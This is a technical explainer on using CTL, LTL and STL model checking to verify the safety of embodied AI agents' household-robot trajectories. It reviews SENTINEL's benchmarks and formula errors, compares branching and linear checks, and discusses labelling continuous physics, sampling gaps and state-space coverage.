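SENTINEL compares the running time of its CTL checker with that of an LTL baseline that checks each trajectory separately. Both use the same rules and parsing. The test used 100 generated trajectories for each of three long tasks, in which the robot had to move, cool or heat an object. The measured time includes parsing the rules, merging the trajectories and checking the properties.

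| Trajectories | CTL on the merged tree | LTL on separate trajectories | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 s | 1.72 s | about 7 times |
| 100 | 0.82 s | 18.00 s | about 22 times |

The baseline takes between 0.17 and 0.18 seconds per trajectory, however many there are. On the merged tree, each trajectory after the tenth adds less than 0.01 seconds on average, because the checker only processes the states after the trajectory branches off from the existing tree.

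The gain comes from processing shared beginnings only once, which isn't specific to CTL. An LTL checker could do the same with an automaton, a simple machine that reads one state at a time and stores only the information the rule requires. For "if the stove is on, it must eventually go off", the automaton needs two memory states, "fine" and "waiting for off". R1 and R2 have the same first three states, so the checker could process these once and store the result, "waiting for off". R2 ends there, so it fails. R1 continues from the stored result, reaches a state with the stove off, and passes. This takes one step per node in the merged tree.

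According to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025), translating an LTLf formula into a deterministic automaton has a doubly exponential blow-up. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the formula's length. Household rules are short, so this is unlikely to matter much here. SENTINEL doesn't compare its checker with an LTL checker that stores shared beginnings, so its experiment shows that merging saves time, but not that CTL is faster than LTL.

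If the time depended only on the number of states, the figures would mean that ten merged trajectories contained only about 1.3 trajectories' worth of distinct states. The runs may have been that similar. Some of the gain may also come from avoiding other work that the baseline repeats for every trajectory, such as preparing the rules.

The team also varied the number of rules from 10 to 100 and then tried 500, which took 1.07 seconds, or about two milliseconds per rule. None of these times include running the agent, which requires calls to a language model and a simulation of every action. Checking the usual five trajectories per task separately would take about 0.9 seconds at the baseline's speed, so merging them saves less than a second. The saving becomes useful with hundreds of rollouts, or if developers repeat the check thousands of times to use the verdicts as a training signal, which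 the team suggests as a future application.

### Mistakes in the example formulas

SENTINEL's appendix illustrates the four operators with a toy task in which a robot has to cut an apple in the living room. Two of the formulas, AG(the table is in the living room) and AF(the robot is holding the apple), match standard CTL, but the other two don't.

The AX example is AX(robot in kitchen → robot in living room). According to the explanation, it is true because the robot is in the kitchen in the first state and in the living room in the next. In standard CTL, AX applies to the entire implication, so the formula means that if the robot is in the kitchen in the next state, it is also in the living room in that same state. This is true whenever the robot leaves the kitchen, even if it goes to the bathroom. The formula that fits the explanation is "robot in kitchen → AX robot in living room".

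The "until" example is AU(apple on table → robot holding apple). "Until" needs two separate conditions, but the arrow combines them into one. In the grammar on Farzan's slides, A must come directly before a "next" or an "until", so this isn't a CTL formula. The correct version is A[apple on table U robot holding apple]. SENTINEL's procedure for this operator does take two conditions, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

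The main text has a similar mistake in its description of a test with metal in a microwave. The formula for the violation is G(microwave on ∧ metal inside), which is true only if the microwave is on with metal inside in every state of the run. The formula should use F instead of G, since one such state is enough for a violation.

The paper is also inconsistent about E, "on some path". The main text says the checker uses E for questions about what the agent can reach, and it lists EG among the operators. The appendix says the team chose to use only A, to make sure that all generated trajectories were safe, and it contains no procedures for E.

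Since the checker supports "not", a tester could still build EF from AG and EG from AF, and both give sensible results at a leaf. But EX p, which should be equivalent to ¬AX ¬p, gives the wrong result there. SENTINEL's AX is always false at a leaf, so its negation is always true. The checker would then report that the robot may be holding the knife in the next state, although a leaf has no next state.

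## What can branching-time formulas say that separate trajectory checks cannot?

For most of the household rules that testers use now, very little. A tester could check each rollout separately against the LTL version of a rule and get the same verdict that a CTL checker gets on the merged tree. *SENTINEL* prints thirteen rule templates, of which eight are prohibitions and five describe what must follow a certain condition. They all fit these patterns:

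| Rule | LTL, on each rollout | CTL, on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never p | G ¬p | AG ¬p |
| If p, then not q | G(p → ¬q) | AG(p → ¬q) |
| If p, then eventually q | G(p → F q) | AG(p → AF q) |
| If p, then q in the next state | G(p → X q) | AG(p → AX q) |
| If p, then r until q | G(p → (r U q)) | AG(p → A[r U q]) |

The letters p, q and r stand for facts about a single state, such as "the oven is on".

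The third pattern shows why the verdicts agree. If a rollout breaks the LTL rule, it contains a state where p holds and q never holds from there to the end. That state is a node in the tree, and the rest of the rollout is a path from that node to an end, so AF q is false there and the CTL rule fails. Conversely, if the CTL rule fails, the tree contains a node where p holds and a path from it to an end on which q never holds. Adding the steps from the root to that node gives a complete path through the tree. Every complete path in a tree of shared beginnings is a recorded rollout, so this path is a rollout that breaks the LTL rule.

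This argument holds only if the tree records where every rollout ends, which the kitchen tree did only with end markers. Rollouts must also share a node only when their labels match, and both checks must treat "next" the same way at the end of a rollout. The argument doesn't apply to a graph that merges equal states, because it contains paths that no rollout took.

Separate checks also show how many rollouts broke the rule, which the verdict at the root doesn't, because the tree fails whether one rollout in five broke the rule or all five did. SENTINEL's safety score is the percentage of trajectories without violations, so computing it requires a result for each rollout.

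### When adding A changes the rule

SENTINEL's pseudocode converts LTL rules with a function named ExpandToCTL, which the paper doesn't define. The obvious method is to put A in front of every temporal operator. This works for the five patterns above but can change the meaning of other rules.

Suppose a hot pan must at some point stand on a trivet for two recorded states in a row. If p means "the pan is on the trivet", the LTL rule is F(p ∧ X p). Two rollouts produce this tree:

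```
root {p}
├── a {p}
│   └── e {}
└── b {}
    └── c {p}
        └── d {p}
```

In the first rollout, the robot leaves the pan on the trivet for one more state and then picks it up. In the second, it picks the pan up immediately, puts it back and leaves it there. Both rollouts satisfy the LTL rule, the first at states root and a, and the second at states c and d.

With an A in front of each operator, the rule becomes AF(p ∧ AX p), which is false at the root. The part in brackets requires p to hold at a node and at all its children. It fails at the root because p is false at its child b, at a because p is false at its child e, and at e because the pan isn't on the trivet there, so the first rollout never reaches a node that meets the condition. The LTL rule only requires each run to contain two consecutive states with the pan on the trivet, while the CTL rule requires each run to reach a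 state where the pan is on the trivet and will still be there in the next state whatever the robot does.

Because the first rollout ends in state e, this result is the same however the checker treats leaves. Without e, the CTL rule would still fail under the strong "next", but it would pass if the checker repeated the last state forever.

The extra A causes a false alarm in this example, but it can also hide a violation. Suppose a safety gate must be closed at the start if the robot will use a knife at any time during the run, written F knife → gate. The gate is open, and the robot uses the knife in one of two rollouts, so that rollout breaks the rule. But AF knife → gate is still true at the root, because the other rollout never uses the knife, which makes AF knife false. The correct CTL formula is EF knife → gate.

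"Or" can cause the same kind of problem. A rule might require that in each run either the window stays open throughout or the extractor hood stays on throughout. The formula AG window ∨ AG hood is stricter, because it requires the same one of the two to hold in every run.

The five patterns avoid these problems because G covers every moment and the condition before the arrow depends on only one state, so it has the same truth value in all rollouts that share that node. *SENTINEL* invites users to add their own rules. A user who adds one with a temporal operator inside F, before an arrow or next to an "or" should check the translation by hand or run the LTL rule on each rollout.

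The LTL formula F G p has no CTL equivalent on infinite runs. On a finite tree that records where each rollout ends, however, it is equivalent to the CTL formula AF AG p, because both require only that p hold in the last state of every rollout.

### Recovery, alternatives and stopping

CTL can express rules about what could still happen after a given state, which separate trajectory checks cannot. The standard example is recoverability, AG EF safe, which means that from every reachable state some continuation leads back to a safe one. The formula AG EF ¬on for the soup task was a rule of this kind.

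On a finite merged tree, however, AG EF safe only requires every rollout to end in a safe state, so checking each rollout separately works just as well. A rule about a particular moment before the end is more useful.

Suppose *spill* is true only in the state right after the robot knocks over a glass of water, and *dry* means that the floor is dry. The rule AG(spill → EF dry) requires at least one recorded path from each spill to a dry floor. In the first rollout, the robot spills the water and leaves it there, so the rule is false. The rule becomes true when the tester adds a second rollout that is identical through the spill but continues with the robot mopping the floor dry.

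Adding the second rollout changes AG(spill → EF dry) from false to true. A rule that every rollout must pass separately can't change this way, because the rollout that failed still fails. If a third rollout branches off earlier and ends with a spill that the robot doesn't mop up, the formula becomes false again. That can't happen with a rule that only one rollout has to pass, since a new rollout doesn't affect one that already passed.

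The rule AG EF safe, which requires that a safe state always be reachable, could distinguish spilled water from a broken vase, which the robot can't repair. However, the requirement is weak, since a robot that mops up only one spill in a hundred could pass. A safe state also counts even if it is brief, as when a robot puts a knife down for a moment and picks it up again. AG EF AG safe is stricter because it requires a way to reach a state after which everything remains safe.

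A branching formula can also show that an alternative remained open. In the kitchen tree, EX(on ∧ near) ∧ EX AG ¬(on ∧ near) is true at the start because one possible next step switches the stove on beside the paper, and another leads to a part of the tree where the stove is never on beside the paper. R3 alone shows the violation, but not that the robot had a harmless option at the same point.

The property "the agent could still stop" needs a more careful formula, because stopping may itself be dangerous. If a robot freezes while pouring boiling water, the water may keep pouring. The formula AG(active → E[¬spill U stopped]) requires that whenever the robot is active, it has some way to stop without spilling first.

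"Could" can refer to what the agent might do or to what the machine is able to do. In a tree of the agent's behaviour, the quantifier E ("on some path") covers only the first. A working stop button doesn't appear in the tree if nobody pressed it during a rollout. To find out whether stopping was possible at a given moment, the tester has to restore the simulator to that moment and send the stop command. If the machine stops, the test shows that it can stop, but not that the agent would choose to.

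Correct merging also matters more for these formulas than for the five household patterns, because the hidden-state problem can make the checker count an option the robot didn't have.

### Plans that keep trying

Researchers in automated planning have long used branching-time conditions for actions with uncertain outcomes, such as a robot trying to pick up a cup and possibly dropping it. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes plans that might succeed (weak), plans that are guaranteed to succeed (strong), and plans that work by trial and error (strong cyclic). A strong cyclic plan can always still finish, and if it finishes, it has reached the goal.

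The plan "try to pick up the cup until it works" shows the difference:

| Type of plan | CTL condition | Does the cup plan meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF goal | Yes; the first attempt may work |
| Strong | AF goal | No; the cup may slip every time |
| Strong cyclic | AG EF goal | Yes; after any number of slips, the next attempt may work |

The third condition has the same form as recoverability. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina describe strong cyclic plans as arguably the standard type of solution when actions have uncertain but observable outcomes. They credit Daniele, Traverso and Vardi with the first CTL definition of these plans, in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999).

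A plan that could go on forever can still be acceptable if repeated failure is unlikely enough. If each attempt works 70% of the time, independently of the others, ten failures in a row happen only about six times in a million (0.3 to the tenth power). *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) states more generally that a strong cyclic plan reaches its goal with probability one if every possible outcome of an action has a nonzero probability.

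For a real robot, the assumption may be wrong. If the cup is too wide for the gripper, further attempts won't help. And if a slip can break the cup, the plan isn't strong cyclic, because the robot can't reach the goal from the state with the broken cup.

*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) describes the options between "all" and "some" as a game in which two players take turns choosing how actions turn out, one trying to make the plan fail and the other trying to make it succeed. If the hostile player controls the whole run, only a strong plan succeeds. If the hostile player goes first and then permanently hands over to the friendly one, a strong cyclic plan is enough. The players can alternate in infinitely many ways, but Pistore and Vardi proved that these produce only eight levels of strictness for goals in LTL. If the goal is just to reach a certain state, only the three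 types in the table remain.

Cimatti's team built a planner, MBP, that takes a model of all possible outcomes and searches for a plan that meets the chosen condition. A tester with a merged tree instead checks the agent's existing behaviour against the condition, using only a sample of the outcomes. The sample can't contain an endless series of attempts, so a rollout that runs out of steps after three slips ends without the agent getting the cup.

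### Questions about a planner's search tree

Some planners produce a tree of possible futures themselves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates many possible continuations, mostly along branches that have scored well so far. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) uses CTL to explain the results of such a search to public transit dispatchers. The planner assigns each new passenger request to one of several vehicles, and the dispatcher may want to know why it picked that vehicle.

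The dispatcher chooses a question template and fills in the passenger, vehicle or event. The program then selects the matching formulas. "Will the passenger be picked up on time?" becomes AG(estimated time ≤ requested time + allowed delay). For "Why not this other vehicle?", the program first checks hard limits, such as AG(passengers ≤ seats), and then the expected delays. If the search hardly explored the other vehicle, the dispatcher can ask for more information, and the program continues the search from that option.

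The paper translates questions into formulas inconsistently. In the introduction, the question of whether the passenger will arrive too late becomes AG(estimated time > allowed time), which is true only if the passenger is late in every state of every future. The later examples correctly use AG to state that the passenger is on time, and then look for violations.

Every formula An and colleagues print uses AG or AF, so none of them needs CTL's extra expressive power. Branching is useful outside the formula, when the program compares the subtree under the recommended vehicle with the subtree under another one.

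Each formula gives a yes-or-no result, but the dispatcher also gets numbers. In one example, the program reports that the planner simulated about 150 future scenarios, with an average delay of 23 minutes (between 19 and 27), and that the vehicle misses the requested drop-off time in about 10% of cases. An AG formula requiring the vehicle to always meet that time is therefore false. The percentage is more useful to a dispatcher, who can't avoid every delay.

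However, this percentage is calculated over the nodes that the search expanded, and MCTS expands some branches more than others. Suppose it expands 80 nodes in a promising branch, with the passenger late in 4 of them, and 20 nodes in a weaker branch, with the passenger late in 12. The combined figure is 16%. The average would be 32.5% if both branches were equally likely, and 5% if the dispatcher always followed the promising one. The 16% depends on how the algorithm divided its search, so it isn't the probability that the passenger will be late, although one of the explanation templates presents such a figure as a chance.

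Counting nodes also distorts the result. A node near the root counts once even if a hundred simulated futures pass through it, while the later part of one long future may count many times. To estimate a probability, the program would have to simulate complete futures in proportion to their likelihood and count those with a delay. Continuing the search from a neglected option, as An and colleagues do, provides more evidence about that option, but the new search also favours promising branches. In their example, the program examined 74 additional scenarios and found that the passenger would arrive too early in 84% of them.

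The team asked 82 participants to rate the CTL-based explanations and two alternatives on a five-point scale in five routing scenarios. One alternative was a map that marked rule violations, and the other was a diagram of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. On average, participants rated the CTL-based explanations highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. This was true in every scenario, both for participants who knew MCTS and for those who didn't.

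The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CTL, because the new explanations were text and both alternatives were pictures. The same text with numbers from an ordinary program might have done just as well. About 73% of the participants were also unfamiliar with this type of transit service, so the results may not apply to professional dispatchers. Participants rated the explanations but weren't tested on whether they made better decisions with them. They gave average scores of 3.96 to 4.08 out of 5 to the statement that the explanation shows how accurate the planning algorithm is, which is a little worrying given how the program calculates its percentages.

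### The case for linear-time checks

A robot in operation has only one past and will have only one future, so rules about a single run are the natural choice for checking it live. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses LTL in this way. One language model proposes the next action, and a program checks it against the current rules before the agent carries it out. If the action breaks a rule, the model has to choose again. A second language model reads completed trajectories and suggests new rules, mostly to prevent wasted effort.

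These new rules have the form G(condition → X action), where the part after the arrow permits or forbids an action. For example, an agent in the game Minecraft that already has a wooden pickaxe must not make another one. Other rules come from error messages, such as one about soaking a rag without first turning on the tap. On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard increased task completion by 25% over the same kind of planner without it. This shows that simple rules about single runs can be useful, although the result doesn't compare LTL with CTL.

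Linear checks are also easier to set up. They don't require merging, so the tester doesn't have to decide when two states are equal. For the rules printed in *SENTINEL*, a tester who uses LTL loses only the time that merging saves, which is negligible for five rollouts. CTL is worth the extra setup when someone wants to check recovery or alternatives. The formulas in *SENTINEL*'s appendix, which use only the path quantifier A, and those of An and colleagues check neither.

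Even LogicGuard has to deal with one branching condition, which is that every state should have at least one permitted action. In CTL, this would be AG EX *true* on the graph of permitted moves. If the second model adds too many rules, they may forbid every action in some state, and the agent gets stuck. None of the learned rules can express this requirement, because each only permits or forbids an action under some condition. When the agent runs out of permitted actions, LogicGuard falls back on a minimal set of handwritten rules, and the second model later revises the rules that caused the conflict.

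## How is continuous physics turned into true-or-false propositions?

A CTL checker requires a true-or-false value in each state for statements such as "the candle is close to the towel", but a physics simulator only computes numbers, such as positions and angles. *SENTINEL* assumes that the simulation environment supplies the labelling function, which converts these numbers into true-or-false values. A wrong label can make the verdict wrong even when the rule and the checking algorithm are correct.

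One of SENTINEL's rules for the simulator AI2-THOR is that a lit candle must never be close to anything flammable, where "close" means within 0.5 m. In CTL, this is AG(lit → ¬close). The label "close" is the result of several steps:

| Step | Candle example | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous motion | The robot carries the candle past a towel | Nothing yet |
| Simulator time steps | The simulator computes the candle's position at short intervals | Motion between two time steps |
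| Recorded states | The tester saves a state after each action | Everything that happens during an action |
| Object metadata | The saved state lists where each object is and whether the candle is lit | Shape, if the list gives only one point per object |
| Predicates (true-or-false tests on objects) | A program computes the distance and compares it with 0.5 m | The difference between 1 cm and 49 cm |

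The third step can lose the most information. An agent in AI2-THOR can name a destination and leave the route to a planner, so a walk across the room may count as a single action.

The last two steps require decisions that the rule doesn't specify. Suppose the middle of a 60 cm wide towel is 0.6 m from the candle. The towel isn't close if measured from its middle, but its nearest edge may be only 0.3 m from the flame. Measuring between the nearest surfaces fixes this. Straight-line distance also ignores walls, so a candle in the bathroom can be "close" to a towel in the next room.

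### How SENTINEL generates its rules

Properties such as whether a towel is flammable come from a hand-written database. One expert tagged categories of objects with hazards, and another checked the tags. For example, an oven is tagged as a "dangerous appliance", a television as "sophisticated electronics", and water as a "liquid". The tags don't depend on the task.

Four experts in simulation and temporal logic then wrote rule templates with placeholders for the tags, such as "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be off". For each scene, a program looks up which objects are present and puts them into the templates. A room with a stove and a washing machine gets one rule for each appliance. A template with two placeholders produces a rule for every pair, so three fire sources and ten flammable objects give thirty rules.

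This is quick and easy to extend, but it produces many rules that have little to do with the task. In SENTINEL's cooking prompt, for example, the robot needs only the oven, but the rules also cover the microwave, the toaster and the stove fan. A more serious problem is that an object without a tag gets no rule. If nobody tagged curtains as flammable, the robot can hold a candle under them and still pass.

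Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, wrote their rules with more help from a language model. The model searched safety documents, drafted formal rules and cited the exact sentences that supported each one. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected the drafts. The process produced 92 verified rules in two days, including rules about food safety and chemical hazards, which were missing from the kitchen tasks of an existing safety benchmark. However, many of the hazards they found, such as bacteria spreading from one food to another, can't be tested in AI2-THOR because the simulator doesn't model them.

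### What the two simulators can label

VirtualHome mainly describes a home in symbols, such as an oven that is off or a pan inside a cabinet. These symbols are enough for rules about the order of events, such as switching an appliance off after use, and for rules like "don't put dirty food in the cooker". VirtualHome also has relations such as "next to", which *SENTINEL* uses in its general template for fire sources. But a tester can't turn "next to" into "within 0.5 m" if the recorded state contains no coordinates.

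AI2-THOR provides coordinates and simulates physical contact, so testers can also check distances and collisions, such as a robot hitting a cabinet with the bottle it is holding. SENTINEL therefore checks high-level plans in VirtualHome and trajectories in AI2-THOR.

### A candle passes between two records

Suppose the robot carries a lit candle in a straight line past a towel, which we treat as a point, and the candle is 0.3 m from the towel at its closest. By Pythagoras, the candle enters the 0.5 m radius around the towel √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 m before the closest point and leaves it 0.4 m after, so 0.8 m of its path is inside the radius.

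If the tester records a state every 1.0 m, two consecutive records can fall on either side of this stretch. For example, records taken 0.5 m before and 0.5 m after the closest point both show a distance of about 0.58 m. Neither gets the label "close", so the rollout passes although the robot broke the rule. If the records start at a random point on the path, the check misses the violation 20% of the time, or 80% of the time with a record every 4 m.

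Running the agent again may not help. If the robot takes the same route and is recorded at the same points, every rollout misses the violation.

Recording more often helps, but however short the interval is, some passes are shorter and can be missed. With a record every 0.5 m, the tester catches every straight pass that comes closer than about 0.43 m. A candle that passes at 0.49 m stays inside the radius for only about 0.2 m, so the tester can still miss it.

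### Widening the radius

The tester can make up for the gaps by requiring a larger distance at each record. Let r be the radius in the rule, v the candle's maximum speed, and dt the time between records. The argument has three steps:

1. Any moment between two records is at most dt/2 away from the nearer one.
2. At that moment, the candle is therefore at most v·dt/2 from a recorded position.
3. Because the towel doesn't move, its distance from the candle can't differ from a recorded distance by more than v·dt/2.

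So if the distance is greater than r + v·dt/2 at every record, it is greater than r at every moment in between. In the example, the candle moves at most 1.0 m between records, so the recorded distance must be greater than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 m, and the records at 0.58 m no longer pass.

The price is false alarms. A candle that passes the towel at 0.8 m obeys the original rule but fails the stricter one. It makes sense to use three results instead of two:

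- If a record shows a lit candle within 0.5 m, the robot broke the rule.
- If every record with a lit candle shows more than 1.0 m, the robot obeyed it.
- Anything else is unclear, and the tester can replay the rollout with more frequent records.

With a record every 0.1 m, the unclear zone shrinks to 5 cm.

If the towel can also move, for example when a person carries it, the tester has to add the towel's maximum speed to v. If the records come after actions instead of at fixed times, dt has to be the longest gap. A 4 m walk with records only at its ends requires a distance of 2.5 m, which is too large for most bathrooms. The planned route is then a better basis for the check, if the simulator provides it. When the robot moves in straight segments, a program can calculate the closest point of each segment to the towel. In the example, the calculated distance would be exactly 0.3 m.

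The candle may also go out between two records. To be safe, the tester can treat it as lit throughout the gap if it was lit at either end. This rule can miss a collision, because contact may last only a fraction of a second. The simulator can instead log each contact as it happens and add the label "a collision has occurred since the last record" to the next saved state.

### When a coarse model is enough

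Replacing exact positions with "close" and "not close" is an example of abstraction, which means replacing detailed states with coarser ones that keep only what the rules mention. Sometimes a checker can prove a rule for the coarse states and apply the result to the detailed ones. This works for "on all paths" rules under two conditions:

- Each detailed state has the same labels as its coarse state, at least for the propositions in the rule.
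- The coarse model includes the starting state, and for every step that is possible between detailed states, it has a step between the corresponding coarse states.

Suppose a detailed path broke an invariant. Replacing each state with its coarse version would give a path in the coarse model with the same labels, so that path would break the invariant too. Therefore, if no coarse path breaks the invariant, no detailed path can. The result extends to every CTL formula whose only path quantifier is A and that applies "not" only to atomic propositions.

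It doesn't extend to "on some path" rules such as recoverability, because a coarse model, like the graph of joined states, can contain paths the robot can't follow.

Suppose the robot starts with a lit candle more than 1.0 m from the towel and moves at most 0.5 m per step. If a record shows the lit candle within 1.0 m of the towel, a controller puts it out before the next movement, and the robot never relights it. Three zones are enough to model this: far (more than 1.0 m), middle (between 0.5 and 1.0 m) and close (up to 0.5 m). A lit candle can't move from far to close in one step, so it must first enter the middle zone, where the controller puts it out. No coarse path therefore leads to a lit candle in the close zone, which proves the rule for infinitely many real paths.

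The proof fails if the robot can move 1.0 m per step, because the candle could then jump from 1.1 m to 0.1 m. A model without a step from far to close would then violate the second condition, so its result would be worthless. The model also assumes that the controller notices every flammable object, but a similar controller tried in SENTINEL missed some.

A merged tree of sampled rollouts doesn't meet the second condition either, because it has no steps for things the agent could do but didn't do in any rollout. Widening the radius closes gaps within a rollout, but it doesn't account for rollouts that were never run.

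### A model that includes the thresholds

In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet use small programs called monitors to convert the continuous readings of a drone that inspects electricity pylons into symbols. One monitor, for example, compares the battery level with two thresholds and outputs "ok", "low" or "critical". The model checker NuXmv then verifies the monitors together with the drone's decision rules, so a badly chosen threshold can show up as a violation.

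The environment in this model can do anything that the developers haven't explicitly ruled out. This is a good way to meet the second condition, since the model is missing a step only if an assumption is wrong. But assumptions can easily be wrong. For example, the assumption that the drone's altitude drops to zero only when it carries out the "land" action rules out a crash.

The developers also have to choose whether to represent distances as real numbers or as whole numbers within a fixed range. With real numbers, NuXmv searches for counterexamples only up to a certain length and can miss longer ones. With whole numbers, the search can be complete, but the model is less accurate. In the drone example, a monitor counts an inspection point as visited when the drone's distance to it is exactly 0. That's reasonable if the model rounds to whole metres, but a real drone would hardly ever measure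 exactly 0.

### Checking symbols before the robot moves

Another option is to check only the plan and leave out the motion. Wu and colleagues built a system that simulates a plan symbolically before the robot carries it out. It starts from a scene description that lists the objects, their properties and their relations. The verifier is deterministic, so the same plan and description always get the same verdict, which can be safe, unsafe or unknown.

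The third verdict is useful because the verifier treats a missing fact as unknown. A CTL labelling function treats any proposition it doesn't list as false. If the scene description doesn't specify what a pot is made of, the labelling function would treat the pot as non-metal and the microwave rule would pass, whereas Wu's system can ask the user.

In the team's main test, which used scene descriptions they had checked by hand, none of the system's plans led to a hazardous action. When a vision-language model produced the descriptions from images of 30 scenes, they were about 76% accurate. The approach can't replace a check of the movement itself, since a plan doesn't specify the route. Wu and colleagues leave continuous physics, such as friction, to future work.

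### Labels from a laser scanner

Labels can also come from a real robot's sensors. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, used a small wheeled robot with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects about five times per second. The robot's model of its possible manoeuvres has only 15 states. When an obstacle appears ahead, a program checks whether any laser points fall within rectangular areas around the robot. If the area to the left is empty, the state the robot would reach by turning left and driving on gets the label "horizon", meaning that no known obstacle lies ahead.

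The checker then tests an LTL formula stating that no safe path leads to a "horizon" state. If the formula is false, the counterexample is a safe path, which the robot uses as its plan. This took less than 22 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In 45 runs in a cul-de-sac, the robot had no collisions, while a simpler controller that planned only one step ahead had three in 45 runs.

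Like the candle check, this system needs a safety margin for the time between readings. Chandler and colleagues add v·dt, plus a tolerance for errors, to the radius of the robot's safe zone. They use the full v·dt because the robot has to react before it gets the next reading. Half that distance is enough when checking a finished recording, which has a reading on either side of every gap.

The team's informal proof that no obstacle enters the safe zone during straight driving assumes that the surroundings are static and the robot doesn't drift sideways. A two-dimensional scanner measures at only one height, so an area that appears empty may contain a tabletop above the beam.

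### Scoring how well the robot obeyed a rule

A true-or-false label is the same for a candle 0.49 m from the towel as for one touching it. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) formulas instead apply to numerical quantities that change over time. Besides a true-or-false result, they can give a score for how clearly a run meets or breaks a rule.

For the rule "the distance is always greater than 0.5 m", the score is the smallest value of (distance − 0.5 m) during the run. If the candle's closest approach is 0.3 m, the score is −0.2 m, and if it is 0.9 m, the score is +0.4 m. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. For the full candle rule, a program can ignore the times when the candle is out.

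The score can be used with the wider radius. If the score calculated from the records is greater than v·dt/2, the robot also obeyed the rule between the records. In the earlier example, the recorded score is about +0.08 m, which is below the required margin of 0.5 m, so it doesn't prove that the robot obeyed the rule between the records.

Scores would also help developers see whether a change made an agent safer, even if the agent still fails some tests. But scores don't account for duration, so holding the candle 0.3 m from the towel for an hour gets the same score as moving it past the towel once at that distance. Scores in different units also can't be compared directly, since being 5 cm too close isn't obviously better or worse than applying 5 newtons too much force.

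An STL formula, like an LTL formula, applies to one run at a time. To apply the candle rule to all rollouts, the tester can take their lowest score. SENTINEL doesn't use STL yet, but suggests it as an extension for limits on speed and force, once the underlying controllers record movements in enough detail.

### Time, heat and deformation

STL can express deadlines, but *SENTINEL* leaves them out because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough. It also leaves out rules that depend on heat exposure or on objects changing shape, because these need more detailed physics than the simulators offer.

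The candle rule therefore uses distance as a substitute for fire risk. A towel that spends one second 0.4 m to the side of a flame breaks the rule but probably won't catch fire. A curtain that hangs 0.6 m above the flame all evening passes, even though rising hot air makes fire more likely there than beside the flame.

Some of the rules printed in SENTINEL need a label that a simulator may not supply. One forbids drinking a liquid while it is hot, but "hot" isn't among the object states in the example prompt for translating rules into LTL. If no recorded state has this label, the check passes whatever the robot does. Testers can find such rules by counting how often each rule's condition was true in the rollouts.

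## How fast do possible futures multiply, and what keeps the check feasible?

An agent in the AI2-THOR simulator has 12 basic actions. If all of them were available at every step, a 20-step task would allow 12^20 action sequences, or about 3.8 × 10^21. A computer that simulated a billion sequences per second would need about 120,000 years to try them all. The real number is different because some actions aren't always possible, such as picking up a cup in another room, and because "pick up" is a separate choice for every object within reach.

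The number of states grows just as quickly. Twenty objects with four yes-or-no properties each, such as open, on, clean and plugged in, can be in 2^80 different states (about 1.2 × 10^24), not counting where anything is. One more object multiplies the total by 16. Computer scientists call this growth the state-space explosion.

A merged tree avoids it, because its size depends only on what the tester recorded:

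| Steps | Possible action sequences | Most nodes in a tree of five rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 248,832 | 26 |
| 10 | 6.2 × 10^10 | 51 |
| 20 | 3.8 × 10^21 | 101 |
| 40 | 1.5 × 10^43 | 201 |

Checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, so a CTL checker can easily handle even the last row. The rapid growth in possible futures is instead a problem for coverage, which is how much of what the agent could do appears in the rollouts.

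### How much do a few rollouts cover?

Checking five sequences out of 3.8 × 10^21 can still be useful because agents don't choose their actions uniformly at random. Suppose an agent takes its usual action 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, and one alternative the other 10%. There are about a million possible sequences, but the 211 with at most two unusual actions account for about 68% of all runs. A modest sample can therefore cover most of the agent's behaviour even though it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

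The rest is where rare accidents are, and five rollouts will usually miss them.

A tester can estimate coverage with a method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The share of rollouts whose label sequence appeared only once is a rough estimate of the probability that the next rollout will have a new sequence. In the kitchen example, all four rollouts had different sequences, so the estimate is 100% and the tester should collect more. If the tester counted individual label sets instead, coverage would look complete after the third rollout, because the first contains three of the four possible sets and the third adds the last one. But that count is little help with rules about the order of events, which depend on whole sequences.

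Coverage also depends on the starting states. *SENTINEL* uses 211 AI2-THOR scenes, which include 75 of the simulator's 115 objects. More rollouts in these scenes won't reveal how an agent handles the other 40.

The merged tree encodes only the states that the sampled runs reached, although the paper describes it as encoding "all reachable states". The paper's conclusion more accurately says that coverage grows with the number of samples.

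### Why not check the full system?

*SENTINEL* gives three reasons for sampling:

- Realistic physical and visual environments have exponentially many states.
- There is no practical way to describe continuous perception, such as camera images, in the symbolic form that a model checker needs.
- There is no practical model of how likely a language model is to produce each output, and probabilistic model checkers need such probabilities.

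A faster computer would help only with the first problem. The other two mean that nobody has a suitable model to check.

The third reason matters even for an ordinary CTL checker, which doesn't need probabilities. A language model that picks its words at random gives a tiny probability to each of a huge range of outputs. If the checker treated all of them as possible, it would correctly but uselessly report that nearly every prohibition fails, because some path in the full tree would include the prohibited action, such as the robot putting the cat in the microwave.

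Several other methods make a full check feasible by restricting the agent, the environment or the rule.

### Exploring only what a fixed policy reaches

A policy determines which action an agent takes in each state. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the checker can ignore the other eleven actions, and only the environment's randomness creates branches.

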